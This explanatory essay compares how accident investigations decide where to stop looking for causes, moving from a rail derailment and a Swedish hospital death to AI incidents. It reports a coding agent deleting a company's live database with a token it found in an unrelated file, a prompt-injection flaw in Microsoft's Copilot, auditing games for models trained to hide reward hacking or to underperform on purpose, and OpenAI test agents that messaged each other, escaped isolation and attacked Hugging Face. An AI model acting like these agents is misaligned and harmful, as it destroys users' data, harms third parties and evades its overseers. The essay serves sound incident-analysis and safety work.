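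The lists overlap more than the table suggests, since the maintenance teams' training also appears on the ATSB chart. In all three analyses, the failed points and the missed inspection were traced to how Network Rail, the company that runs Britain's tracks, managed maintenance. Underwood and Waterson added a sixth level to the ATSB chart for the regulator, although they did not think its actions had much effect.

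They concluded that all three models let them examine the whole system. The ATSB and AcciMap results each fitted on one diagram, which makes them easier to explain to people outside the investigation. STAMP showed more clearly who controlled whom and what feedback was missing, but it required more steps and more information. They thought AcciMap would have taken about as long as STAMP if they had added its two companion diagrams, which show the people involved and how information passed between them.

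This is evidence against the strong form of "what you look for is what you find". The analysts found causes in the company's management even when they used a model descended from the Swiss cheese model, and they reached much the same findings with a systemic model that took twice the effort.

Underwood and Waterson cite some other comparisons that favour systemic methods more clearly, such as Herrera and Woltjer's comparison of FRAM with STEP, a method for plotting events in sequence. The choice of older method may partly explain the disagreement, because the Australian bureau had already built organisational influences into its model.

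### One official report behind three analyses

The agreement about Grayrigg is also less impressive than it looks, because the analysts all took their facts from one investigation. *Derailment at Grayrigg, 23 February 2007* (2008), an early edition of the official report by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), has 27 pages on Network Rail's management and 14 on safety regulation. The analysts worked from a later edition, and with so much material on management, they would have found it hard to overlook management's role.

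The two researchers also knew all three methods. One applied the ATSB model and STAMP, the other applied AcciMap, and they discussed their differences until they agreed. Their study therefore compares how models organise known facts. It cannot show which facts investigators would have collected if they had started with a different model.

AcciMap has a level for national government, but the official report contained nothing to put there. STAMP analysts ask how an organisation has changed. Network Rail had changed a great deal since it took over the tracks in 2002, but the researchers could not tell whether these changes had made an accident more likely. Investigators using either model at the time would have had a reason to look for the missing information. Underwood and Waterson accepted this but doubted that a different model would have been enough, since the investigators might still have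 lacked the time or the evidence.

Allford and Wood (2021), in *Accident Analysis Benchmarking Exercise*, took the stronger view that an analytical model determines in advance what an investigation must reveal, and that analysts then use the same model to interpret the findings. They were reporting on a project in which volunteers from government, industry and universities applied various methods to past accidents, including the 2005 explosion at the Texas City oil refinery and the fire at the Buncefield oil depot later that year. The project could not directly test their view either, because the teams worked from existing investigation reports and chose their own accidents. If two teams disagreed, the fact that they had studied different accidents might explain it as well as their different methods.

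### A patient's death in Solna

In October 2010, a 51-year-old woman with severe heart disease received an artificial heart valve at Karolinska University Hospital in Solna, near Stockholm. She also received a temporary pacemaker, worn outside the body. Her heart stopped the next day, but staff revived her and she improved.

On the evening of 16 October, the thoracic intensive care unit had several emergencies and too few nurses to staff all its rooms. A doctor judged the woman well enough to spend the night in the cardiac intensive care unit and go to an ordinary ward the next day. She became a "satellite patient", meaning that cardiac staff looked after her while the thoracic doctors remained responsible for her treatment.

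The fullest account of that night is *Dödsfall på hjärtklinikens hjärtintensivavdelning N25 vid Karolinska Universitetssjukhuset i Solna* (2013), the final report by SHK, Sweden's accident investigation authority, on a death in the heart clinic's intensive care ward.

1. A cardiac nurse took down the patient's details by telephone on a loose sheet of paper. The patient arrived soon after nine, during a shift change, while a confused patient was taking up much of the staff's time.
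2. One assistant nurse attached the heart monitor while another entered the patient's details in the monitoring system. Nobody had told the second one about the pacemaker, so the box for it stayed empty. Without that tick, the system can mistake pacemaker pulses for heartbeats and give no alarm when the heart stops.
3. The nurse responsible for her had to accompany the confused patient to an X-ray examination. A colleague took over and temporarily had eight patients.
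4. Between 23:01 and 01:00, the system registered seven alarms for a fast heartbeat. Somebody at the nurses' station silenced all seven, although the staff later said they had noticed no alarms from this patient.
5. At about 02:30, a nurse found her without a pulse. Doctors could not revive her.

### Three mandates and three teams

In *One event, three investigations*, Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2017) compared three bodies' inquiries into the same event in Swedish health care. They knew of no other event in Swedish health care that three bodies had investigated at about the same time.

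| | Hospital | Regulator | Accident authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it began | The head of the department where she died commissioned it | The hospital reported the death, as the law required | The authority decided for itself after seeing news reports |
| Question | What happened, why, and how can the hospital prevent a repeat? | Has the hospital met its legal duties on safety? | What happened, why, and how can others prevent a repeat? |
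| Team | Five hospital staff, four of them from cardiology | Three officials, with a medical adviser | Three members, with five specialists in behaviour, medicine and medical technology |
| Duration | 4 months | 24 months | 33 months |
| Report | 14 pages | 18 pages, ten of them by the adviser | 81 pages |

The regulator, the National Board of Health and Welfare, supervised hospitals. The accident authority, SHK, had no supervisory role and did not assign blame. By law, it could address its recommendations only to regulatory authorities.

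Wrigstad and colleagues started from the principle "what you look for is what you find". They thought that bodies with such different public roles might investigate differently and reach different conclusions, in which case the three reports together might explain more than any one alone.

### Four causes, listed twice

The researchers found instead that the hospital and the accident authority had listed nearly the same causes. The regulator added no causes, because its task was to review the hospital's work.

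| Hospital | Accident authority |
|---|---|
| Poor handover between staff and between departments | Poor handover between staff |
| No formal routine or clear responsibilities for moving patients between units | The way staff looked after satellite patients |
| Too few nurses on the night shift | Staff's ability to keep watch over the patient |
| Staff's knowledge of the monitoring system and temporary pacemakers | Routines for the monitoring system and how staff used it |

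Wrigstad and colleagues classified each cause by its distance from the death. All eight causes fell within the period of about six hours between the patient's transfer and her death. Four lay within the cardiac unit, four involved its relations with other parts of the hospital, and none lay outside the hospital.

The accident authority spent about eight times as long on its investigation as the hospital did and called in outside experts, but the extra resources seemed to make surprisingly little difference. Both accounts concentrated on the same six hours, which took up three and a half of the authority's four and a half pages describing the event and nine of the 13 boxes on the hospital's chart.

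Wrigstad and colleagues also found that the three reports shared an idea of what an accident is. They argued that all three present the death as the result of a departure from a safe way of working that the staff could and should have followed. None of the investigators treated the staff's ability to improvise as something that normally keeps patients safe. The investigators attributed the monitoring failure to what the staff did or failed to do, because the manufacturer had found no fault in the equipment.

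### The cause that SHK put first

The accident authority's own conclusion does not entirely fit this description. SHK concluded that the event was caused by deficiencies in how the hospital managed and directed the work ("brister inom ledning och styrning"). These had created unsafe conditions, which made the four listed failures possible. The comparison includes the four failures but not the management deficiencies behind them.

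That problem had existed for much longer than six hours. Rules from 2005 required hospitals to have a management system for quality and patient safety, but Karolinska did not have a complete one. As an example of the effects, SHK describes two conflicting written instructions for the cardiac unit. The older one said that one of the three night nurses should have no patients of her own so that she could help the others. The newer one divided the patients among all three nurses by room. The unit's head nurse told the investigators that the nurses should have divided the patients by how much care each patient needed, but the document with that rule did not take effect until three months after the death.

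The claim that every cause lay in the last six hours therefore depends on which part of SHK's conclusion the researchers counted. Their scheme would probably class the lack of a management system as a cause that arose outside the department and before the patient was admitted.

Wrigstad and colleagues knew that SHK had criticised the management, but they saw this as a demand for closer control of the staff. That view has some support, since SHK thought the hospital had left too much of the daily work to employees' own knowledge and to informal notes. But SHK also said that it looks for weaknesses in organisations and does not normally name individuals' mistakes as the basic cause of an accident. The three inquiries may have shared the idea that safety comes from following proper procedures, but SHK blamed the hospital for not having them.

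Even with this correction, none of the three named a cause outside the hospital. The nearest SHK came was in its seven recommendations to three national authorities. In one, it asked the Medical Products Agency to examine whether manufacturers' instructions are suitable for everyday use.

### Earlier warnings and the shortage of beds

Wrigstad and colleagues criticised the accident authority for mentioning 17 incident reports about heart monitoring in the same unit without asking whether the equipment and the work were badly matched. The manual had more than 350 pages, and the researchers doubted that all its intended users would read and understand it.

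The warnings before the woman's death were weaker than the figure of 17 reports implies, because SHK searched the hospital's reporting system for the years 2006 to 2012 and the count includes her death and some later incidents. Four reports concerned a pacemaker that nobody had marked in the monitoring system, and only two of those, both from 2008, came before her death. But staff said they did not report everything. In one unreported case, they went to check an alarm for a loose electrode and found the patient on the floor in cardiac arrest.

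After the two reports in 2008, managers reminded staff of the guidelines at meetings, but the same omission happened again in 2010. About ten years before the woman's death, staff at the hospital's other site, in Huddinge, had also misread a pacemaker's pulses on a monitor and switched off the alarm, and the patient died. Some staff were given disciplinary warnings. If an investigation treats such a mistake as a personal failing, a warning or a reminder will seem sufficient, and the display will stay the same for the next person who has to read it.

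The hospital's medical technology department could have written a shorter guide to the monitoring system. But its representatives told SHK they doubted they could guarantee the guide's accuracy, and that the department would become responsible for the product if the guide contained an error. This obstacle existed long before the patient arrived and was unrelated to the nurses' vigilance.

The investigators also knew that the shortage of beds was not unusual. The regulator's report describes it as a recurring problem in thoracic surgery. SHK showed that the woman's transfer was not an isolated case by citing a five-week survey from 2010, in which Karolinska averaged six satellite patients a day and the Stockholm region averaged 31. It recommended that the health care inspectorate check how hospitals keep such patients safe, but did not investigate why there were so many of them.

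Wrigstad and colleagues suggested questions that would have taken the inquiry further. How long had Sweden been short of intensive care beds, and which political decisions had contributed to the shortage? Why did sending the patient to a busy cardiac unit seem better than sending her to her intended ward a few hours early? Why did she need a different monitor when she moved between two intensive care units in the same hospital?

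Investigators do sometimes go that far. The board that examined the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 traced the accident partly to the end of the Cold War. NASA had lost its main political reason for human space flight and could not obtain larger budgets, but it had kept its ambitious plans.

### A shared model, or simply the right causes

The accident authority, SHK, had 33 months, so lack of time cannot easily explain why it stopped at the hospital's management. This counts against the simplest version of Rasmussen's theory, in which investigators with more resources should trace causes further back. The hospital department and SHK listed similar failures, although the department was investigating itself and SHK had chosen the case and reported to nobody at the hospital. Who commissioned the investigation therefore made less difference than one might expect.

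Wrigstad and colleagues attributed the similarity to a way of thinking shared by people who investigate harm to patients. They added that such explanations meet psychological needs. After a death, it is reassuring to believe that somebody departed from a safe procedure and that closer control will prevent a repeat.

Their earlier work supports the idea of a shared model. In *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation*, Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2014) examined 55 internal investigations at a university hospital in southern Sweden. They asked managers what had happened to 254 of the recommendations. Of these, 175 were for changes a department could make by itself, and only seven required action by someone outside the hospital. The researchers had expected this because of the investigation method, which came from a national manual that the team in Solna also used.

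However, managers at that hospital had acted on only one of the seven recommendations that extended beyond it, compared with 82 of the 175 local ones. Investigators may therefore propose local changes because the recipient can make them, which fits Rasmussen's rule about available cures. The same rule could apply in Solna. A head of department cannot create intensive care beds for the whole of Stockholm, and SHK could address its recommendations only to regulators. If so, the two bodies may have stopped near the same place for different practical reasons, not because they shared a model.

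It is also possible that the near causes were the right ones. If somebody had ticked the pacemaker box, the system would have been more likely to give an alarm when the patient's heart stopped, and a proper handover would have made the tick more likely. These causes explain well why nobody noticed the cardiac arrest at once, which is all that SHK claimed to explain. They explain her death less well. The autopsy found extensive new damage to the heart muscle, a complication of her disease, so an earlier alarm might not have saved her.

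Correctly identifying the near causes may not be enough to prevent another death. The head of the heart clinic addressed one of the listed causes directly by deciding that the clinic would no longer accept satellite patients from the thoracic clinic unless its own doctors took over responsibility for them. SHK noted that neither the clinic nor the hospital seemed to have made a general decision about satellite patients from elsewhere. Investigators who treated the shortage of beds as a cause, rather than as background to one transfer, would have had more reason to ask for such a decision.

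A shared model is therefore a plausible explanation for the similar findings, but the limits on what each body could recommend may also have contributed, and this case does not show how much each mattered. The three inquiries were also not fully independent. The regulator was reviewing the hospital's investigation, so its agreement about the causes adds almost nothing. Wrigstad and colleagues acknowledged that a hospital's completed inquiry becomes a main source for the authorities and may influence how they understand the event. SHK conducted its own interviews and obtained the manufacturer's alarm records, but it had read the hospital's notification to the regulator before deciding to investigate, and a representative of the regulator followed its work.

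The agreement between the hospital and SHK is therefore best treated as two partly connected results, not three separate ones. The agreement would be stronger evidence if SHK's team had chosen its lines of inquiry before reading anything the hospital had written about the causes.

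## AI failures: how access, records and tools limit the causes found

In Solna, investigators could examine the heart monitor and interview the nurses. After an AI failure, much of the evidence is computer records that belong to several companies, and some of it disappears almost immediately. AI agents, which are models that use tools such as browsers and databases to carry out tasks, leave more records than simpler systems. But investigators must still obtain those records and know how to use them.

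### A coding agent deletes a database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and the backups stored with it by sending a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The main first-hand account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted the next day.

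Bubbles, a news aggregator, carries a summary of the sequence Crane reported:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in a test version of the service when it found that its login details did not match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway.
3. It searched for a token, a digital key that authorises commands, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
4. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it also gave its holder the power to delete live data.
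5. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation. Railway kept the backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too.

The Verge reported in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* that PocketOS eventually got the data back, and warned that some of the details came from the chatbot itself.

### Which records exist, and who has them

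An investigator would probably start with the transcript, which records the agent's instructions, actions, outputs and, if it was kept, written reasoning. But PocketOS was only one of four companies involved. Railway was better placed to explain why its system had accepted the command, Cursor knew how its product connected the model to its tools, and Anthropic had the model's internals and training data. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out that signs of an AI incident are often spread across several organisations, so none can see them all.

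Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, ranked AI evidence by how quickly it decays. The chips running a model may overwrite its working memory before it has finished a request. The full text the model received, including any documents the system retrieved for it, usually vanishes with the request unless somebody logged it. Logs last longer, but they exist only if the company had switched logging on. The model and its training data are the most stable evidence, and often the best evidence of where a fault originated, but they usually stay with the developer, so the organisation that first suffers the harm often cannot examine them.

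Companies also delete records deliberately. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, noted that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. It had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing. Privacy is a good reason to keep records only briefly, but an investigator who starts more than 30 days after an incident may find no transcript.

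People outside these companies usually have to rely on news reports. Because outsiders seldom know the exact causes, Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, proposed that experts infer the likely technical ones. With this method, the cause of a chatbot's offensive remarks about minority groups was labelled "distributional bias". Ezell and colleagues thought more information might lead to a more precise cause, such as poor instructions to the people who had rated the chatbot's answers. The analysis stopped at "distributional bias" because the public information ran out, which is one of Rasmussen's three reasons for stopping.

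### Three domains of causes

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three domains and list the records an investigator needs to test each one. The last column applies their framework to the PocketOS deletion.

| Domain | What it covers | Records that help most | Possible cause at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and methods, the developer's standing instructions, the code that connects the model to its tools | Standing instructions, logs from the connecting code, technical documents, lists of recent changes | Training that rewarded finishing a task over asking for help |
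| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, and the information available to the agent | The user's instructions, files and web pages the agent read, tool permissions and errors | A token with far more power than the task needed |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The model's written reasoning, its answers and its actions | Deleting a volume on a guess |

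Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" as a label for observable behaviour and do not assume that agents think as people do. They also warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action. The written reasoning is still valuable evidence because it can help an investigator test causes in all three domains.

Ezell and colleagues used a security flaw called EchoLeak to show how little outsiders can establish. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions that led Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, to reveal confidential data. They could tell from public information that Copilot's filters had not caught the instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a request from its user or had identified them as malicious and obeyed them anyway. An investigator would need the model's written reasoning and detailed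 logs to find out, and Microsoft's documentation to judge whether its repair was adequate.

Ezell and colleagues' framework fits better in the complex linear family, with the Swiss cheese model, than with the domino model, although their description of incidents as arising from a "chain of causes" sounds like the latter. In their framework, system and contextual factors together make a cognitive error more likely, and the error then leads to the incident. They say they drew on systems safety, but the framework does not cover how organisations monitored one another or why a danger grew unnoticed.

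Ezell and colleagues based their framework on methods for analysing human error, which trace accidents from organisational practices down to an individual's mistake. One such method, from aviation, has separate levels for organisational influences and unsafe supervision, but none of the framework's three domains is specifically about either. An investigator could record a missing safeguard as a system factor without asking who had approved the product or what deadline they faced. Ezell and colleagues say their categories are not exhaustive, so an investigator could add these questions. Answering them would require different records, such as the documented design decisions and approval procedures that Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving.

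### A systemic alternative

CAST is an accident-analysis method based on Leveson's systemic model, STAMP. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies a related method, STPA, to an AI agent working inside an AI company. Analysts normally use STPA to find hazards before an accident, but Mylius suggests that it could also support incident response. With either method, analysts map the controllers, which in an AI system may be people, teams, programs or AI agents.

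In the PocketOS case, an investigator using CAST would treat all four companies as controllers. The investigator would ask why nobody at PocketOS knew what the token could do, how Railway would have learned that customers' agents could delete live data by mistake, and whether Cursor or Anthropic would have heard about it if their safeguards had failed in smaller incidents before. An investigator using the three domains could also find the token, but might classify its excessive permissions as a contextual factor and stop there.

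Answering these wider questions would require files from four companies and interviews with people there. If Crane's post were the only evidence, as one official report was for the Grayrigg analyses, CAST would probably produce a longer list of unanswered questions and few additional causes. An investigator with better access could still use that list to decide what to request.

### What each level of access can show

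Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. An investigator with black-box access sees only a model's inputs, outputs and outward behaviour. Grey-box access adds records of how a company used the model, such as logs, instructions and tool calls. White-box access includes the model itself, its training data and its complete records. In practice, investigators often have a mixture, such as logs without the instructions that were in force.

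They illustrate the difference with an invented incident. A financial advisory firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks, the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. Somebody may have poisoned the examples used to fine-tune the model, corrupted a document the assistant consults, or hidden malicious instructions in its input. A model update or weak controls on transactions could also be a cause.

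| Investigator | Access | Causes it can examine | What it finds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside regulator | Black-box | Only outward behaviour, partly by testing an imitation of the model | The harm is systematic, but could come from either the model or its inputs | Low |
| Advisory firm | Grey-box | Malicious instructions, corrupted documents, failed transaction controls | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the controls ran as configured | Medium |
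| Model provider | White-box | Poisoned training data, hidden backdoors, changes to the model | Poisoned fine-tuning examples explain the steering | High |

The firm cannot find the poisoned examples in its own logs, because the provider holds them. The regulator is in an even worse position because, by the time it investigates, the provider has updated the model, so further tests might be on a different system from the one that misled the clients.

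Dehghantanha and Homayoun invented the incident, so it illustrates their argument but does not test it. The "high" confidence depends not only on access but also on techniques for tracing behaviour to training data, which they caution are often approximate and difficult for others to reproduce. A regulator that cannot see the data must also trust the provider's account, and the provider may prefer some explanations to others.

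White-box access does not guarantee that investigators will find the cause either. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had full access to the model but could say only that several changes, each apparently beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination, because the interaction between them was hard to untangle.

The causes on an investigator's list also matter. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list consists of attacks, technical faults and the possibility that a model worked normally but still did harm. Even without access to the model, the regulator could ask why the firm had let an AI assistant carry out transactions and what its managers had expected to go wrong. Nothing on the list would prompt these questions.

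### Do better tools find more?

Nobody knows the full cause of most real incidents, so it is hard to compare investigators' tools. Researchers avoid this problem in auditing games, in which they train a model to have a hidden behaviour and ask others to find it.

Marks and colleagues ran such a game at Anthropic in 2025. They had trained a model to conceal an objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how developers score a model's answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected the objective. In a later game by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately performed badly on tests. People cannot usefully replay a game once they know the answer, so it is difficult to test one tool after another.

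Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as an investigator. They created 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. The investigator could always chat with the model it was investigating and usually had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 52% and 58%. Each used a helper model to write many varied prompts and collect the answers. One of them also used a technique from Marks and colleagues' study, in which the model under investigation writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. This tool exposed a model that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The clue was that the model kept inventing users who said they worked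 at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped to find that behaviour.

White-box tools, which give access to a model's internals, raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on one of the easier groups of models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models trained more strongly against confessing. Sometimes a tool provided a good clue and the investigator did not know how to use it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool pointed to text about competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

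One result bears directly on "what you look for is what you find". Some investigators could read summaries of earlier conversations by Petri, an automated auditing program whose standard instructions focus on a fairly narrow set of situations, many of them opportunities for serious sabotage. Investigators with the summaries found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for those without, but they found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. They also questioned the model about a third as often. In half of their runs, they used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as a drive for self-preservation, which investigators without the summaries almost never considered.

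The summaries thus changed both which behaviours the investigators looked for and which they found. The result resembles that of the checklist experiment, in which professionals looked at fewer pieces of evidence, but the investigators here were copies of one AI model. Finding a planted habit is also easier to score than explaining an accident, because an accident may have no single correct explanation.

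### Tools that must name one agent and one step

Reading a long transcript takes time, so researchers have tried to automate the search for causes. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave AI models transcripts of failed tasks that several agents had worked on. Each model had to name the agent responsible and the step at which that agent made the decisive error.

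They defined that error with a counterfactual test. An agent's error at a given step is decisive if the run failed but would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and the later steps changed accordingly. When several errors are decisive, the earliest counts as the right answer.

The test resembles Ladkin's. Choosing the smallest *t* is a stop rule, and it is explicit, unlike most of those in earlier sections. It also limits the search to things an agent did. In the PocketOS case, such a tool might identify the decision to delete the volume or the search for a token as the cause. Even a perfectly accurate tool could not identify the token's excessive power or the missing confirmation, because neither is something an agent did.

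Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels before they agreed on final answers. The best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step where it went wrong was right 14.2% of the time. In one method, the model read the transcript a step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it detected, which could easily be harmless.

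AI models identify the causes of failures more accurately when they have fuller records. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, tested models on 220 failures. With only the agents' outputs, their standard method identified the right agent in 54% of cases and the right step in 17%. Adding the agents' inputs and information about the system raised these figures to 66% and 30%. Rerunning the system from suspicious steps raised the figure for steps to 33%. Chen and colleagues also judged that in at least 21% of Zhang and colleagues' cases, nobody could reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone.

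Chen and colleagues used a different stop rule. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a fact-checking agent lets it through. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the invented fact is the decisive error because it came first. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the check failed. Both rules give a definite answer, but a developer would try to improve the first agent under one and the checker under the other.

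Experts often disagree when they must decide for themselves which steps contributed to a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three specialists to mark every such step in 289 transcripts. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16% were marked by all three specialists, and 56% were marked by just one. The analysts judged errors against their own idea of a correct run. In one example, an analyst who expected the agents to start with a web search saw an error in a solution that started with code, while another analyst accepted it.

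In and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had underestimated AI models by accepting only one answer. When they ranked steps by how many specialists had marked them, the models' rankings were much closer to the specialists' than chance would produce. The criticism is fair, but ranking several plausible steps is easier than naming one. The specialists could mark as many steps as they liked, so some of their disagreement may also reflect how thorough or strict each was.

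A newer collection, Who&When Pro, avoids disputes about the cause of each failure by using deliberate errors. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, Liu and colleagues took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the 12,326 that then failed, so they know for certain that the inserted error made the difference. But the collection's 18 types of error concern what agents perceive, plan, do or check, so a tool tuned to it learns to look for mistakes by agents. *DeFA* (2026) tests another method on 300 of these runs and accepts more than one answer for some of them.

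Zhang, Chen and In and their colleagues tested AI models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well be more accurate. Even with more accurate models, investigators would still have to decide whether to blame the agent that invented a fact or the one that failed to check it.

### Three experts look at the deletion

All three of Rasmussen's reasons for stopping apply to the PocketOS deletion.

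Missing information makes it hard to trace causes further back than the agent's decision. Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data and received what he called a written confession. A model's explanation after the event is another output and may not describe what led to the action, though it is tempting to end an inquiry there. Investigators of older accidents had similar trouble continuing "through" a human operator. In Crane's case, Anthropic could run further tests on the model, but PocketOS could not inspect its internals.

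The agent's decision also fit a familiar story. A news report in the AI Incident Database, *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), described the tool as having gone "rogue". The OECD's machine-written entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributed the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". Anyone who counted causes from such entries would find many bad decisions by agents but few cases where a company had issued an overly powerful token.

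Other people stopped looking for causes once they found one they could see how to fix. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* pointed to the decision to give an agent access to the live service, access that a company can refuse to give. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane gave more weight to the surrounding systems than to the model's decision, stressing the lack of a confirmation step, the backups on the same volume and the tokens' broad permissions.

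Crane had good reason for this, because a confirmation step or separate backups would have limited the damage whatever the model did. His account also directs attention to his suppliers. An investigator working for Railway would probably have said more about the fact that PocketOS had left a powerful token in an unrelated file and had no easy way to restore its data.

A person's expertise can affect the stopping point as much as their interests do. Three specialists with no stake in the outcome might reach these conclusions:

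| Specialist | Probable cause named | Why the search ends there | Remedial action | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model specialist | The model guessed and took an irreversible action without asking | This is a known kind of model failure | Train the model to ask before deleting anything | The transcript and white-box access to the model |
| Security engineer | An unprotected token could delete live data | Excessive permissions are a familiar fault with a standard cure | Limit each token to one task and one environment | PocketOS's files and Railway's permission settings |
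| Product manager at a hosting company | One command could erase live data and backups without confirmation | The company can change its own product | Add a confirmation step and store backups separately | Railway's design decisions and customer complaints |

All three causes pass a counterfactual test. PocketOS would probably have kept its database if the model had asked first, if the token had covered only web domains, or if Railway had required a person's confirmation. The specialists differ in which of these facts they regard as the fault and which as the background. The model specialist takes it as given that a model will encounter powerful tokens and must behave safely around them, while the security engineer takes it as given that a model will sometimes guess wrongly.

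A team with all three specialists would be less likely to settle on one cause, but it would still need evidence from several companies. TechSpot notes that Railway had been promoting AI coding agents to its customers. The team might ask whether anyone at Railway had reconsidered the delete command before promoting them. Investigators inside Anthropic could not find this out by testing the model, however thoroughly they did it.

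## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: three investigations of one event

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had not intended the agents to communicate, escape or attack Hugging Face.

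By the end of August, OpenAI, Hugging Face and a small team from two outside organisations had each published an account of the incident. The three groups named different causes, whereas in Solna the hospital and the accident authority had listed nearly the same causes for a patient's death.

### One attack, two separate inquiries

The first public account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company knew that AI agents had attacked it but did not know whose they were. It thought the attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an openly available model that had none. It wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting, and it informed law enforcement.

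This interpretation was reasonable but also familiar. Hugging Face's main evidence was a log of the agents' actions, which did not show who had started the agents or why.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to examine its test runs. A day later, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had held part of the explanation for several days.

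### Three reports

Hugging Face published a fuller timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, calls it extremely detailed. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the timeline covers roughly 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July.

The other two reports appeared on 26 August, one of them written by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), answered seven questions about the agents. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and joined them under contract.

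| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues | Hugging Face (notice and timeline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered it | OpenAI | OpenAI and METR, by agreement | Hugging Face |
| Dates covered | 20 April to 20 July, and the response afterwards | 26 June to 13 July | 9 to 13 July |
| Main evidence | Its own logs, and records of tests and training | More than 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 transcripts, conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | A log of more than 17,000 actions |
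| Analysts | OpenAI staff, with the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers | Three outside researchers, using OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face staff, using the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and outside forensic specialists |
| Causes named | Training that rewarded cheating, persistent models, contact between agents, impossible tasks, gaps in isolation and monitoring | Impossible tasks, a shared software store, long runs, a mistaken belief about how OpenAI marked the tasks | Two weaknesses in how the company processed datasets |
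| Remedies proposed | Stronger isolation, monitoring of models' reasoning, more alignment training, clearer incident response | None, because the agreement excluded them | Repair of both weaknesses, new credentials, stricter controls, faster alerts |

Hugging Face's remedies concern things it controls, as Rasmussen's rule about available cures predicts. The company could repair its own software but could not change how OpenAI trains models.

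OpenAI could do much more, and most of its remedies correspond to a cause it had named, in line with "what you find is what you fix". But two of the causes have no clear remedy. No OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, ExploitGym, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym after the incident, but its plan does not include checking that the tasks in future tests can be solved. The plan also does not include making models less persistent, and OpenAI considers persistence crucial for complex work.

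### What METR agreed to investigate

METR and OpenAI reached their agreement on 29 July. It contained seven questions, which in shortened form were:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
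6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

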